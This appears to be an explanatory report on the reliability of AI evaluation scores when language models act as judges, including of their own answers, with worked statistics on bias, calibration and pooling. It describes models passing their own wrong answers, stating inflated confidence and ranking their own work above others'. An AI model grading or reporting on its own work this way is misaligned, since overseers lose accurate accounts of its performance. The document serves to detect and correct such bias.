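# Reliability of AI evaluation scores when human verdicts are few and models grade themselves

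## Human verdicts, model verdicts and calibration data

People usually evaluate an AI system by giving it a set of tasks, marking its answers and reporting the share that pass. A program can mark some answers by running code or comparing a number with the known solution. Much of what people ask of a large language model (a text-producing system such as ChatGPT or Claude) can't be checked this way. A person has to decide whether a medical explanation is acceptable or a summary is faithful. That decision is a human verdict when evaluators use it as their reference.

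Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so evaluators often have a model, called a judge, do the grading. Sometimes the judge is the model being evaluated. This is called self-assessment, a term that also covers a model's own estimate of how well it did. Whichever model is the judge, the resulting percentage looks like a human approval rate but measures model approval, which can differ greatly from human approval.

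Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, and people would accept 60% of them if they read them all. The assistant grades its own answers and passes 81%. The team behind it can have people check only 100 answers, which it picks at random. The team therefore knows the 81% and the 100 human verdicts, but not the 60%.

### Why human verdicts are scarce

Human verdicts are hard to collect, most obviously because they can require experts. For *GDPval* (2025), a test built from real professional work, experts in each occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had made them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. At that pace, the 100 checks in the example would take more than 100 hours, and checking all 10,000 answers would take one full-time expert about five years.

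Even writing the marking scheme is expensive. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing 3,108 accepted schemes, or about $29.50 each at $100 an hour. A model wrote comparable ones for about $0.02 each. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted a test of health advice for Japan and paid physicians roughly 860,000 yen for about 80 hours of revising the criteria and grading. The physicians gave verdicts on 997 items, and the main judge then gave 110,808 verdicts. The commercial judges they priced cost between $0.0008 and $0.006 per verdict, so grading all 10,000 answers in the example would cost between $8 and $59.

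Few users leave verdicts on the responses they get. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, 372 developers produced about 36,000 turns of conversation and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. At that rate, the example's team would get about 60 ratings, all from people who chose to click. A missing rating does not mean approval, either. In the chat logs behind *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), positive feedback is rare and complaints are frequent in later turns. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes thumbs and short replies as noisy and skewed toward crude accept-or-reject judgements.

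The feedback users do write can still contain information that a judge misses. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint, then kept the cases in which only the revision made with the complaint fixed the fault. On real conversations, a judge preferred the repaired answer in 34% of those cases for one revising model and 54% for another. These figures are shaky because a model also decided which revisions counted as repaired, and hand checks agreed with it only weakly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). The results are firmer for faults the researchers planted themselves, where hand checks agreed well (0.81) and the judge preferred the repaired answer 55% and 81% of the time.

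### How the judge's number becomes the score

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found manual labelling of its full set "not feasible", so it had an expert label 320 responses, compared those labels with a model judge's, and used the judge to grade everything. This is more care than many evaluators take. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a common approach in which evaluators collect expert ratings on a convenient sample, check that agreement with the judge meets some threshold, and then rely on the judge alone. The human ratings are used to justify relying on the judge but not to calculate the final result.

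Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. In 2025, 46% of the papers used a model judge and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% explicitly compared the two. Over the whole period from 2020, 254 of the 679 papers that used a judge made the comparison. Papers with a judge were somewhat more likely than others to include human evaluation, so judges have not simply replaced people. Papers that had both sets of verdicts often did not compare them.

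Published scores seldom show who did the grading, so a dashboard that reads "81% correct" looks the same whether clinicians or the assistant itself graded the answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, note that evaluators typically publish the raw score, which is the share of answers the judge passes, with no statement of uncertainty.

A model can end up grading itself even when the judge was chosen for good reasons. Hisada and colleagues compared nine judge configurations against their physicians' verdicts, and the best performer was Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the 18 models they were evaluating. They acknowledged this and regraded part of the results with a judge from another developer. A team that uses a single model for everything may not notice that it is grading itself.

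### Two meanings of calibration

Researchers use "calibration" for two different tasks, which are easy to confuse in self-assessment because the same model may both grade its answers and assign a probability to each.

One use of human verdicts is to measure a model judge's errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a large set of answers has only the judge's verdicts and a small calibration set has both human and judge verdicts. Each calibration record holds the question, the answer, a person's verdict and the judge's verdict. It should also include the date, the judge's version and instructions, and who the person was, since all of these matter.

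The other use is confidence calibration, which means checking whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a model gives each of 1,000 answers a 90% probability of being right, about 900 of them should be correct. Each record contains the answer, the model's stated probability and the human verdict, so a judge model isn't needed.

Both jobs need human verdicts, but success at one does not bring success at the other. If the assistant in the example said "60% sure" about every one of its 10,000 answers, its confidence would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling a good answer from a bad one. A judge that never states a probability can still be useful if its error rates are known.

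### Measuring the judge on 100 answers

In the example, people accept 60 of the 100 answers they check. (In a real sample, the count would be near 60 rather than exactly 60.) Comparing their verdicts with the assistant's own grades gives a two-by-two table.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say correct | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| People say incorrect | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

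Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, here 57 out of 60, or 0.95. Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails, here 16 out of 40, or 0.40. Human verdicts determine which answers count as correct. The judge's raw score is too high because it passes most of the incorrect answers and rejects few of the correct ones.

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which here is 0.35. It equals the difference between the judge's pass rates for correct answers (95%) and incorrect ones (60%). A judge that passed everything would have a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a J of 0. A judge that passed a random 81% of answers, regardless of whether they were correct, would have a sensitivity of 0.81, a specificity of 0.19 and also a J of 0. Its raw score would still match the assistant's.

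Plain agreement is a poor substitute for these numbers. The judge and the people agree on 57 + 16 = 73 of 100 answers, but two graders who passed 60% and 81% of answers at random would agree on about 56.2%. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible, which gives (73 − 56.2) / (100 − 56.2), or about 0.38. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, kappa doesn't show whether the judge tends to pass bad answers or fail good ones.

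All of these are estimates from a sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For the human pass rate of 60 out of 100, the interval is roughly 50% to 70%. Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions, gives intervals of about 0.86 to 0.98 for sensitivity and 0.26 to 0.55 for specificity. The specificity interval is much wider, partly because only 40 of the 100 answers were incorrect. Grading more answers with the judge alone does not narrow the interval for sensitivity or specificity.

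### What makes a calibration set good

The number of human verdicts needed depends on their purpose. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found in *ALTRA-TEST* that about 100 items are often enough to decide whether a judge can replace a human annotator, though their test needs at least three human verdicts on each item. Estimating a score takes more. In an example from Lee and colleagues, where the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and the raw score is 30%, getting an interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 human-checked answers, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

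The team should choose those answers at random, because a judge's reliability varies with the material. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* cites work on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 (weighted kappa) across 21 aspects of the same task. A convenience sample with too many of the easy aspects would overstate the judge's reliability.

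The answers should also come from the system whose score is in question, because a judge's error rate can vary with the models being compared, even when its instructions stay the same. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked people and GPT-4 to pick the better of two answers. GPT-4 matched people about 70% of the time when the two models were close in quality and nearly always when they were far apart. The judge itself can also change, because companies alter the hosted models behind the names. For this reason, *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 judges tested in March and April 2026, warns against treating its results as authoritative beyond those dates.

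Finally, human reviewers should decide without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's. When a reviewer disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the reviewer its reasoning, and in 34% of cases the reviewer was willing to switch. Verdicts collected after reviewers see the judge's reasoning would therefore overstate its accuracy. Reviewers also influence each other. In SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, experts scored twice, the second time with their colleagues' scores in view. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that their chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that rise may come from experts correcting genuine mistakes, but nobody can tell how much.

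### People disagree too

The human verdicts used as a reference also disagree with each other. In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, two human reviewers picked the same answer 81% of the time when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included. The 81% figure became a familiar benchmark for model judges, partly because GPT-4 reached 85% with ties excluded. In a 2026 study by Hisada and colleagues, physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts about whether a response met a given criterion (kappa 0.51).

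How often human reviewers agree depends more on the task than on the year. Two reviewers marking Brazilian university entrance exams for *BLUEX v2* (2026) agreed on 94.5% of criteria, using a marking scheme that settled most marking decisions in advance. Experts comparing AI-written research reports for *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) agreed only 58% of the time, although that figure is based on just 50 judgements.

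A rough calculation shows how reviewer error affects a calibration set. Assume that every answer has a right verdict and that two physicians get it wrong independently and equally often. Agreement of 75.6% then implies that each is wrong about 14% of the time, so a flawless judge would match a single physician on only 86% of answers. If 60% of answers are correct, as in the example, the flawless judge would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. Reviewer error of this size can therefore make a good judge look mediocre, but it could hardly produce a specificity of 0.40 alone.

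Whether a judge is "as good as a human" depends on which human verdicts it is compared with. All nine of Hisada and colleagues' judge configurations scored 0.80 to 0.85 against the physicians' final, reconciled verdicts (on balanced F1, where 1 is perfect). That is higher than the physicians scored against each other (0.76), but lower than the two physicians on each case scored against the reconciled verdicts (0.86 and 0.90). The second comparison favors the physicians, because their own verdicts went into the reconciled set. A fairer one holds a person out and tests whether the judge or that person agrees better with the remaining reviewers. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) did this on three software-engineering benchmarks, and the best judges from the original studies fell below the human baseline overall. Omar and colleagues replaced one human verdict per item with a judge's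 and checked whether the panel's verdicts were still consistent with each other. They were in 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt.

Adding reviewers averages out individual mistakes, but it doesn't settle whose verdict should count. Narayanan compared one judge's scores with those of the two panels that rated SummEval's 1,600 summaries. The correlation was 0.55 with the three experts and 0.04 with the five crowdworkers. A single crowdworker's scores correlated with the rest of the panel's at about 0.62, so the crowdworkers were not rating at random. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did. This is a single dataset, the two panels followed different procedures, and Narayanan does not identify the cause of the disagreement. Still, the example's 60% can only be read as the pass rate that one kind of reviewer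 would give under one set of instructions.

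## Working out how far a self-graded score can be wrong

The judge's two error rates account for the whole 21-point gap between the 81% the example assistant gives itself and the 60% that people would accept. The same rates can also be used to calculate what the raw score would be if the assistant were better or worse.

### From error rates to the raw score

Let θ be the true pass rate (the share of answers people would accept) and p the raw score the judge gives on average. Correct answers make up a share θ of the total, and the judge passes a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Incorrect answers make up the other 1 − θ, and the judge passes a fraction of those equal to 1 minus its specificity. Adding the two gives:

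p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

In the example this is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.57 + 0.24 = 0.81. About 30% of the answers the assistant passes are wrong. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the same equation applies to judges that pick the better of two answers. The raw win rate then estimates how often the judge picks a model's answer, which can differ from how often people would pick it.

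Subtracting θ from both sides gives the bias:

p − θ = (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) − θ × (1 − sensitivity)

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge passes, and the second counts correct answers that it fails. The two cancel when θ equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). The raw score is too high when θ is below that threshold and too low when θ is above it. The threshold is 0.75 for Lee and colleagues' example judge, which has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. For the assistant grading itself, the threshold is 0.60 / 0.65, so its score is too high if people would accept less than about 92% of its answers.

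| People would accept | Judge passes | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | +60 |
| 30% | 70.5% | +40.5 |
| 60% | 81% | +21 |
| 80% | 88% | +8 |
| 92.3% | 92.3% | 0 |
| 100% | 95% | −5 |

With these error rates, the equation becomes p = 0.60 + 0.35θ, where 0.35 is Youden's J. An assistant that got everything wrong would give itself 60%, and a real 10-point improvement would add only 3.5 points to its raw score.

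A low J narrows the gap between models' raw scores. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had models grade each other on MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with images and a known answer key. As a judge, GPT-5.5 passed 84.4% of correct answers and 40.2% of incorrect ones. The models' true accuracy ranged from 27% to 64%. At GPT-5.5's error rates, the least and most accurate models would get raw scores of about 52% and 68%, which would shrink the gap between them from 36 points to 16.

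At the threshold, the raw score is right only because the judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections happen to cancel out. Suppose the example's team had first tried its judge on easy questions, where people accept 92% of answers. It would have found almost no bias and 91% agreement with people. On hard questions, where people accept 30%, the same judge would accept 70.5%. Choi and colleagues give a real case of agreement that sounds better than it is. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when judging GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a text-only multiple-choice test. GPT-5.5 had got 80.5% of the questions right, so a judge that passed every answer would have been 80.5% accurate.

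The equation is exact for any one set of answers. The table also uses it to predict the scores of better or worse assistants, which assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, and they may not. When Mistral Large judged biology answers in Fiedler's study, its J was about 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B.

### Why more model verdicts do not help

The usual 95% interval for a share p of n answers is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If the assistant passes 81% of 10,000 answers, the margin is 0.008, so the interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.82. This is a good interval for the share of such answers the assistant would pass, but it is narrow and wrong for the share people would accept.

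| Self-verdicts | Usual 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 to 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 to 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 to 0.82 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.809 to 0.811 |

None of these intervals contains 0.60. With a raw score of 81%, the interval would include 0.60 only if the assistant had graded 13 or fewer answers. As the assistant grades more answers, the team becomes more confident in the wrong score.

A self-graded score has sampling error, because only some of the possible answers were graded, and judge error, because the model grades some of them wrongly. Grading more answers reduces only the sampling error. The score's expected squared error is its sampling variance plus its squared bias, which for the 10,000 self-verdicts is 0.000015 + 0.0441, so nearly all of it comes from judge error. A random sample of n human verdicts has no judge error, and its sampling variance is 0.24/n when the true rate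 is 60%. Five or six human verdicts would therefore be about as accurate, on average, as the 10,000 self-verdicts. The team's 100 human verdicts will typically miss the true rate by about 5 percentage points, compared with 21 for the self-verdicts.

Lee and colleagues simulated their example judge grading 1,000 answers at each of 21 true pass rates from 0% to 100%, and repeated the simulation 10,000 times. The interval around the raw score almost never contained the true pass rate, except at a few of the 21 rates. They also found bias in real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The raw win rates based on GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts were biased for all six models they examined, and some judges' raw verdicts also put models in the wrong order.

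Grading the same answers again doesn't expose the error either, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. *Reliability without Validity* describes judges that reproduce their own verdicts almost perfectly (reliability above 0.95) while strongly favoring answers in one position, first or second.

Averaging the scores of several judges can help if their mistakes differ, but it cannot remove a mistake they share. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, averaged the scores of six judges from six companies on 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained human raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.47), but the judges' averaged scores did differ significantly (p = 0.00019), mainly because the judges overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those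 on another. A conventional check would have missed this, since the judges' agreement with the raters on 30 essays per topic was "substantial" by the usual labels (a weighted kappa of 0.66).

The judge's bias also affects comparisons between two models. If the judge has the same error rates for both, the difference between their raw scores is J times the true difference, which is too small but has the right sign. If the error rates differ, the sign can change. In Fiedler's math questions, the two models' true accuracies were 0.3 points apart, but the raw scores from Mistral Large put them 4.6 points apart in the opposite direction.

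### When one model supplies both the forecast and the outcome

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, urge researchers to publish a measure of confidence calibration with every benchmark result. The standard measures need only a stated probability and a verdict for each answer, so they can be computed even when the same model supplies both. The check is then circular, because it compares the model's probabilities with its own verdicts.

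Suppose the assistant states 80% confidence in every answer and passes 81% of its answers when it grades them. Its confidence is off by 1 percentage point when measured against its own verdicts, but by 20 points when measured against human verdicts.

The Brier score shows the same thing. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better. With self-verdicts the score is 0.81 × 0.2² + 0.19 × 0.8² = 0.154, and with human verdicts it is 0.60 × 0.2² + 0.40 × 0.8² = 0.28. An assistant that answered "50%" every time would get 0.25, which is better than these forecasts do under human verdicts.

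The evaluation is completely circular when the team derives the self-verdicts from the assistant's own confidence. Suppose the team asks the assistant how likely each answer is to be correct, and counts everything at or above some cut-off as a pass. Every pass then has a higher confidence than every fail. Researchers often measure this kind of separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one (ties count as half). A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. AUROC measured against these self-verdicts is always 1, even if the assistant chose its probabilities at random. In that case, AUROC measured against human verdicts would be about 0.5.

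The assistant in the example could state 100% confidence in every answer it passes and 0% in every answer it fails. Of every 100 answers, people reject 24 that it passed and accept 3 that it failed, so its Brier score against human verdicts would be 27/100.

| Stated confidence | Brier score, self-verdicts | Brier score, human verdicts | AUROC, self-verdicts | AUROC, human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
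| 80% on every answer | 0.154 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% on passes, 0% on fails | 0 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.675 |

A model often gives its confidence and its verdict in separate steps, so the two overlap only partly. The effect on the score then depends on whether they go wrong on the same answers. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that grading errors unrelated to the confidence pull AUROC toward 0.5 without favoring any method of estimating confidence, while errors related to it push the result in a consistent direction. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for the effect of unrelated errors. If half of the answers are correct and the grader gets a random 10% of verdicts wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured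 as 0.74. Because random errors lower the score in this way, only shared errors can make a model's confidence look more informative than it is.

Santilli and colleagues showed that confidence methods and graders can share errors related to answer length. Some confidence methods depend on how long an answer is, and so do graders that count overlapping words. Length alone looked like a competitive measure of uncertainty under those graders but ranked last under model judges. They recommend model judges for this reason, but warn that using one model as both judge and source of confidence would probably inflate the result. They did not test this, and they expect the effect to be limited because their judges seldom erred on short factual questions. That reason does not apply to the example, where the judge is wrong on 27% of answers. Models also tend to favor their own work, which gives the forecast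 and the verdict another error in common.

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) first had each model grade its own answers, but the researchers read through the answers and found that smaller models sometimes misgraded them. They then switched to a single fixed judge, GPT-4o-mini, and compared its verdicts with those of three people on 100 responses (a kappa of 0.82).

Confidence looks much less informative when the verdicts come from another source. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) covers 17,420 self-evaluations by 13 models. On average, the models' stated confidence was only 0.005 higher when their self-evaluation was right than when it was wrong, and in 40% of the combinations of model and dataset it was higher when they were wrong. Judges supplied the reference verdicts, so grading noise could have hidden some of the difference, but it was still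 only 0.008 where the judges were unanimous. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by using the answer key for MMMU-Pro. They found all eight models overconfident on average, by 10 points for the best model and almost 60 for the worst. The 20 points in the example are well within that range.

### Mixing human verdicts with self-verdicts

A team with 100 human verdicts and 10,000 self-verdicts may simply put them together, using the human verdict where there is one and the self-verdict everywhere else. If w is the share of answers with a human verdict, and people check a random selection, the pooled score is on average:

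w × (human pass rate) + (1 − w) × (raw score)

For the example this is 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 81%, or 80.8%. The human verdicts have removed 0.2 of the 21 points.

| Answers with a human verdict | Pooled score | Remaining error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80.8% | 20.8 |
| 10% | 78.9% | 18.9 |
| 50% | 70.5% | 10.5 |
| 75% | 65.3% | 5.3 |
| 100% | 60% | 0 |

People would have to check about 9,500 of the 10,000 answers to bring the error down to 1 point. When they check only some of the answers, the pooled score blends the share people would accept with the share the assistant would pass, so it changes with the proportion checked. If people check half of the answers one month and a tenth the next, the score rises from 70.5% to 78.9% even though the assistant hasn't changed.

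The 100 human verdicts are far more useful when kept separate from the self-verdicts than when pooled with them. By themselves, they settle only the 100 answers they belong to. With 60 of those answers accepted, the true rate for all 10,000 could lie anywhere from 0.6% to 99.6%, according to bounds given by Choi and colleagues. Because the team chose the 100 at random, it can treat them as representative of the 9,900 unchecked answers and narrow the range to roughly 50–70%. Pooling discards that inference and fills the 9,900 gaps with self-verdicts. Correction methods keep it and use the human verdicts to estimate and remove the judge's error. In Arawjo's simulations, statistical tests were still miscalibrated when human labels replaced some of the judge scores.

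Pooling can make a score less accurate if people don't check a random selection. This can happen when they review only the answers that the judge failed, which many teams would find natural as a kind of appeal. If the error rates in the sample hold throughout, the assistant fails 1,900 of its 10,000 answers, of which 300 are correct. Reviewing all 1,900 would restore those 300 and raise the score from 81% to 84%, but the reviewers would never see the 2,400 wrong answers that the assistant passed. Reviewing the 8,100 passes instead would give 57%, which is much closer to the truth, but would take more than four times as much work.

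### How to spot each fault

An uncorrected score usually appears under a name like "accuracy" or "quality", in a text that mentions automatic grading but doesn't give the number of human verdicts. Some authors report how well the judge agrees with humans, but readers can't work out the bias without the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Arawjo's checklist for authors also asks for the judge's exact version and instructions, how they picked the items for human labeling, and which correction they applied. If the text names no correction, the score is probably uncorrected.

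Readers can check what a published interval covers by recomputing its margin. If the margin equals 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of answers the judge graded, it covers only sampling error. For example, the formula gives a margin of 0.8 points for a score of 81% from 10,000 answers. The width of an interval that also allowed for the judge's errors would depend mostly on the number of human verdicts, and would barely shrink if the judge graded ten times as many answers.

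To check a confidence calibration result, a reader needs to know who decided which answers were correct. The result is circular if the same model stated the confidence and graded the answers, or if a "pass" means a stated confidence above some cut-off. Near-perfect separation of right from wrong answers on open-ended questions is a reason to check for this, and so is an average confidence that closely matches the raw score but not the pass rate in whatever human sample exists. The choice of grader can matter even when the model isn't grading itself. When Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favorable grader for each of 14 confidence methods, one method went from placing in the top three in 12.5% of comparisons to doing so in 50%.

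Pooled scores often come with labels like "human-validated" or "human-in-the-loop" and a single total for the number of verdicts. To judge such a score, a reader needs to know how many of the verdicts came from people, how the team chose the answers people checked, and the separate pass rates for human and model grading. For example, a report that gives only "80.8% of 10,000" hides the gap between a 60% pass rate on the 100 answers people checked and an 81% pass rate on the 9,900 the assistant graded.

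## Checking whether a model can grade itself

The example assistant passes 60% of its own wrong answers. It may be equally lenient with anyone's wrong answers, or more lenient with its own. The remedy depends on which is true, because grading with another company's model removes any bias the assistant has toward its own answers, but the new judge could be just as lenient.

### Leniency toward all answers

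*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had each model judge all of the feedback. Human experts marked the feedback from six of the models. Against those verdicts, most judges had a sensitivity above 96% but a specificity below 25%, so they passed more than three-quarters of the bad feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, 53.5%, but the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%. Its Youden's J was therefore 0.37, about the same as the example assistant's 0.35. Taking the majority verdict of all 14 judges did not help, as its specificity was only 19.2%.

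Such leniency is easy to miss when few answers are bad, and only about 7.5% of this feedback was bad. Judges' estimates could also be too low. People accepted 92.8% of the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, so the least accurate estimate was 17.6 points too low. The study covers one task, and its judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have different error rates.

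### Preference for one's own answers

A model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) accounted for this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 clinical questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank from the seven other judges and subtracted the rank from the model that wrote it. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges favored their own answers, though by very different amounts.

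| Judge | Average rank of its answers (1 is best) | Places it moved its own answer up | Extra points it gave itself (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The small effect for Qwen 3.8 27B could be noise from careless ranking, which pushes every answer toward the middle of the list and so raises those that belong near the bottom. Careless ranking can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers were already near the middle, and it would have lowered Claude Opus 5's answers.

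GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers more than two places higher than the other judges did, even though it scored them 0.75 points lower. A strict judge can give every model low scores and still put itself ahead. For a team that reports a pass rate, the last column matters more than the ranks. It shows that four of the eight judges clearly scored themselves higher than the others did, two scored themselves lower, and two were within 0.02 points of the others' scores. Self-preference therefore affects comparisons between models more consistently than it affects a single model's pass rate.

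Leaving a judge's own rank out of the average also matters. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) shows that including it pulls the average toward that rank and multiplies the measured bias by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of judges. With eight judges, a bias of 1.22 places would become 1.07.

The preference persisted under several changes to the setup. It was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions when the judges had no scoring criteria, and between 0.53 and 0.62 places in 200 simulated consultations. But the physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments have so far been compared only with those of other models. If it rewards something that physicians also value and the other judges miss, some of its preference could be correct. Biases that the judges share are also a problem. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places,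 and Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long responses kept their high scores even after researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

When a program can check the answers, other judges aren't needed. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge their own and each other's work against yes-or-no criteria, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. Using only the criteria an answer had failed, they divided how often each judge wrongly passed its own answers by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

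On IFEval, a test of following simple instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, meaning that the model was more likely to pass its own failed answers than an unrelated model's, but only two were statistically significant. The effect was much larger on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with ratios of 20 for GPT-5, about 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even a twentyfold difference may involve few answers, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on that test were right.

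The third test, HealthBench, consists of 5,000 medical conversations with more subjective criteria. The reference was a majority vote of five judges. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4 to 5 points out of 100, relative to its average error across all the models, and Gemma 3 4B by about 11. Both Llama models had ratios below 1, meaning they judged their own failures more strictly than other models' failures.

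### How much remains after a control

A model can also pass its own failures for reasons other than favoring itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge that got a question wrong often can't tell which of two answers to it is better, and may pick its own almost by chance. The paper's control keeps the question and the better answer but replaces the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model. If the judge picks the substitute as often as it picked its own answer, it isn't favoring itself.

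They reran four earlier studies this way, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs of answers. Only 10.4% of the self-preference found by the original method exceeded the control. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and in 44% the judge favored its own answer no more than the substitute.

The remaining 10.4% is an average over very different judges. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 62.0% of the time, 19.3 points more often than it chose the substitute. Llama 3.2 3B chose its own wrong answer 12.6 points less often than the substitute. More of the effect tended to remain in larger models, and most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the average may understate self-preference in current judges.

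Pombal and colleagues checked for the same problem by sorting the programming answers into four groups by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three groups and to zero in the easiest. Difficulty explains some of the original twentyfold difference, but a large preference remains on the answers that are harder to judge.

Some judges favor other models' answers over their own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paired answers of roughly equal quality, with scores from two outside models that differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. They asked each of 20 judges about every pair twice, swapping the order, and counted how often it picked its own answer both times. The baseline was how often it picked a given answer both times when neither was its own. Eight judges favored themselves, nine favored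 others and three did neither to a meaningful degree. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. A team therefore can't assume even the direction of its own judge's error. The baseline doesn't correct for general preferences, so a judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still appear to favor itself.

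### What happens when the judge knows the author

Hiding model names does little to reduce the preference. When Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 of their questions with a model name on every answer, the average preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges were probably responding to something in the answers themselves, such as style or formatting.

Telling a judge that the work is "your own" has a clearer effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task with no writing style to recognize. Ten models each made 30 sets of 20 story elements, chosen from a fixed list of 200. The same models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores. The average difference fell to 0.003 points after the researchers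 adjusted for the quality of each set and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores.

The next experiment paired sets that a judge had scored almost equally and labeled each one as "your own selection" or as from "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Sets labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher, while their true source made no significant difference. Six of the ten judges both raised the scores of sets labeled as their own and lowered the scores of the rest. The other four showed only part of this pattern.

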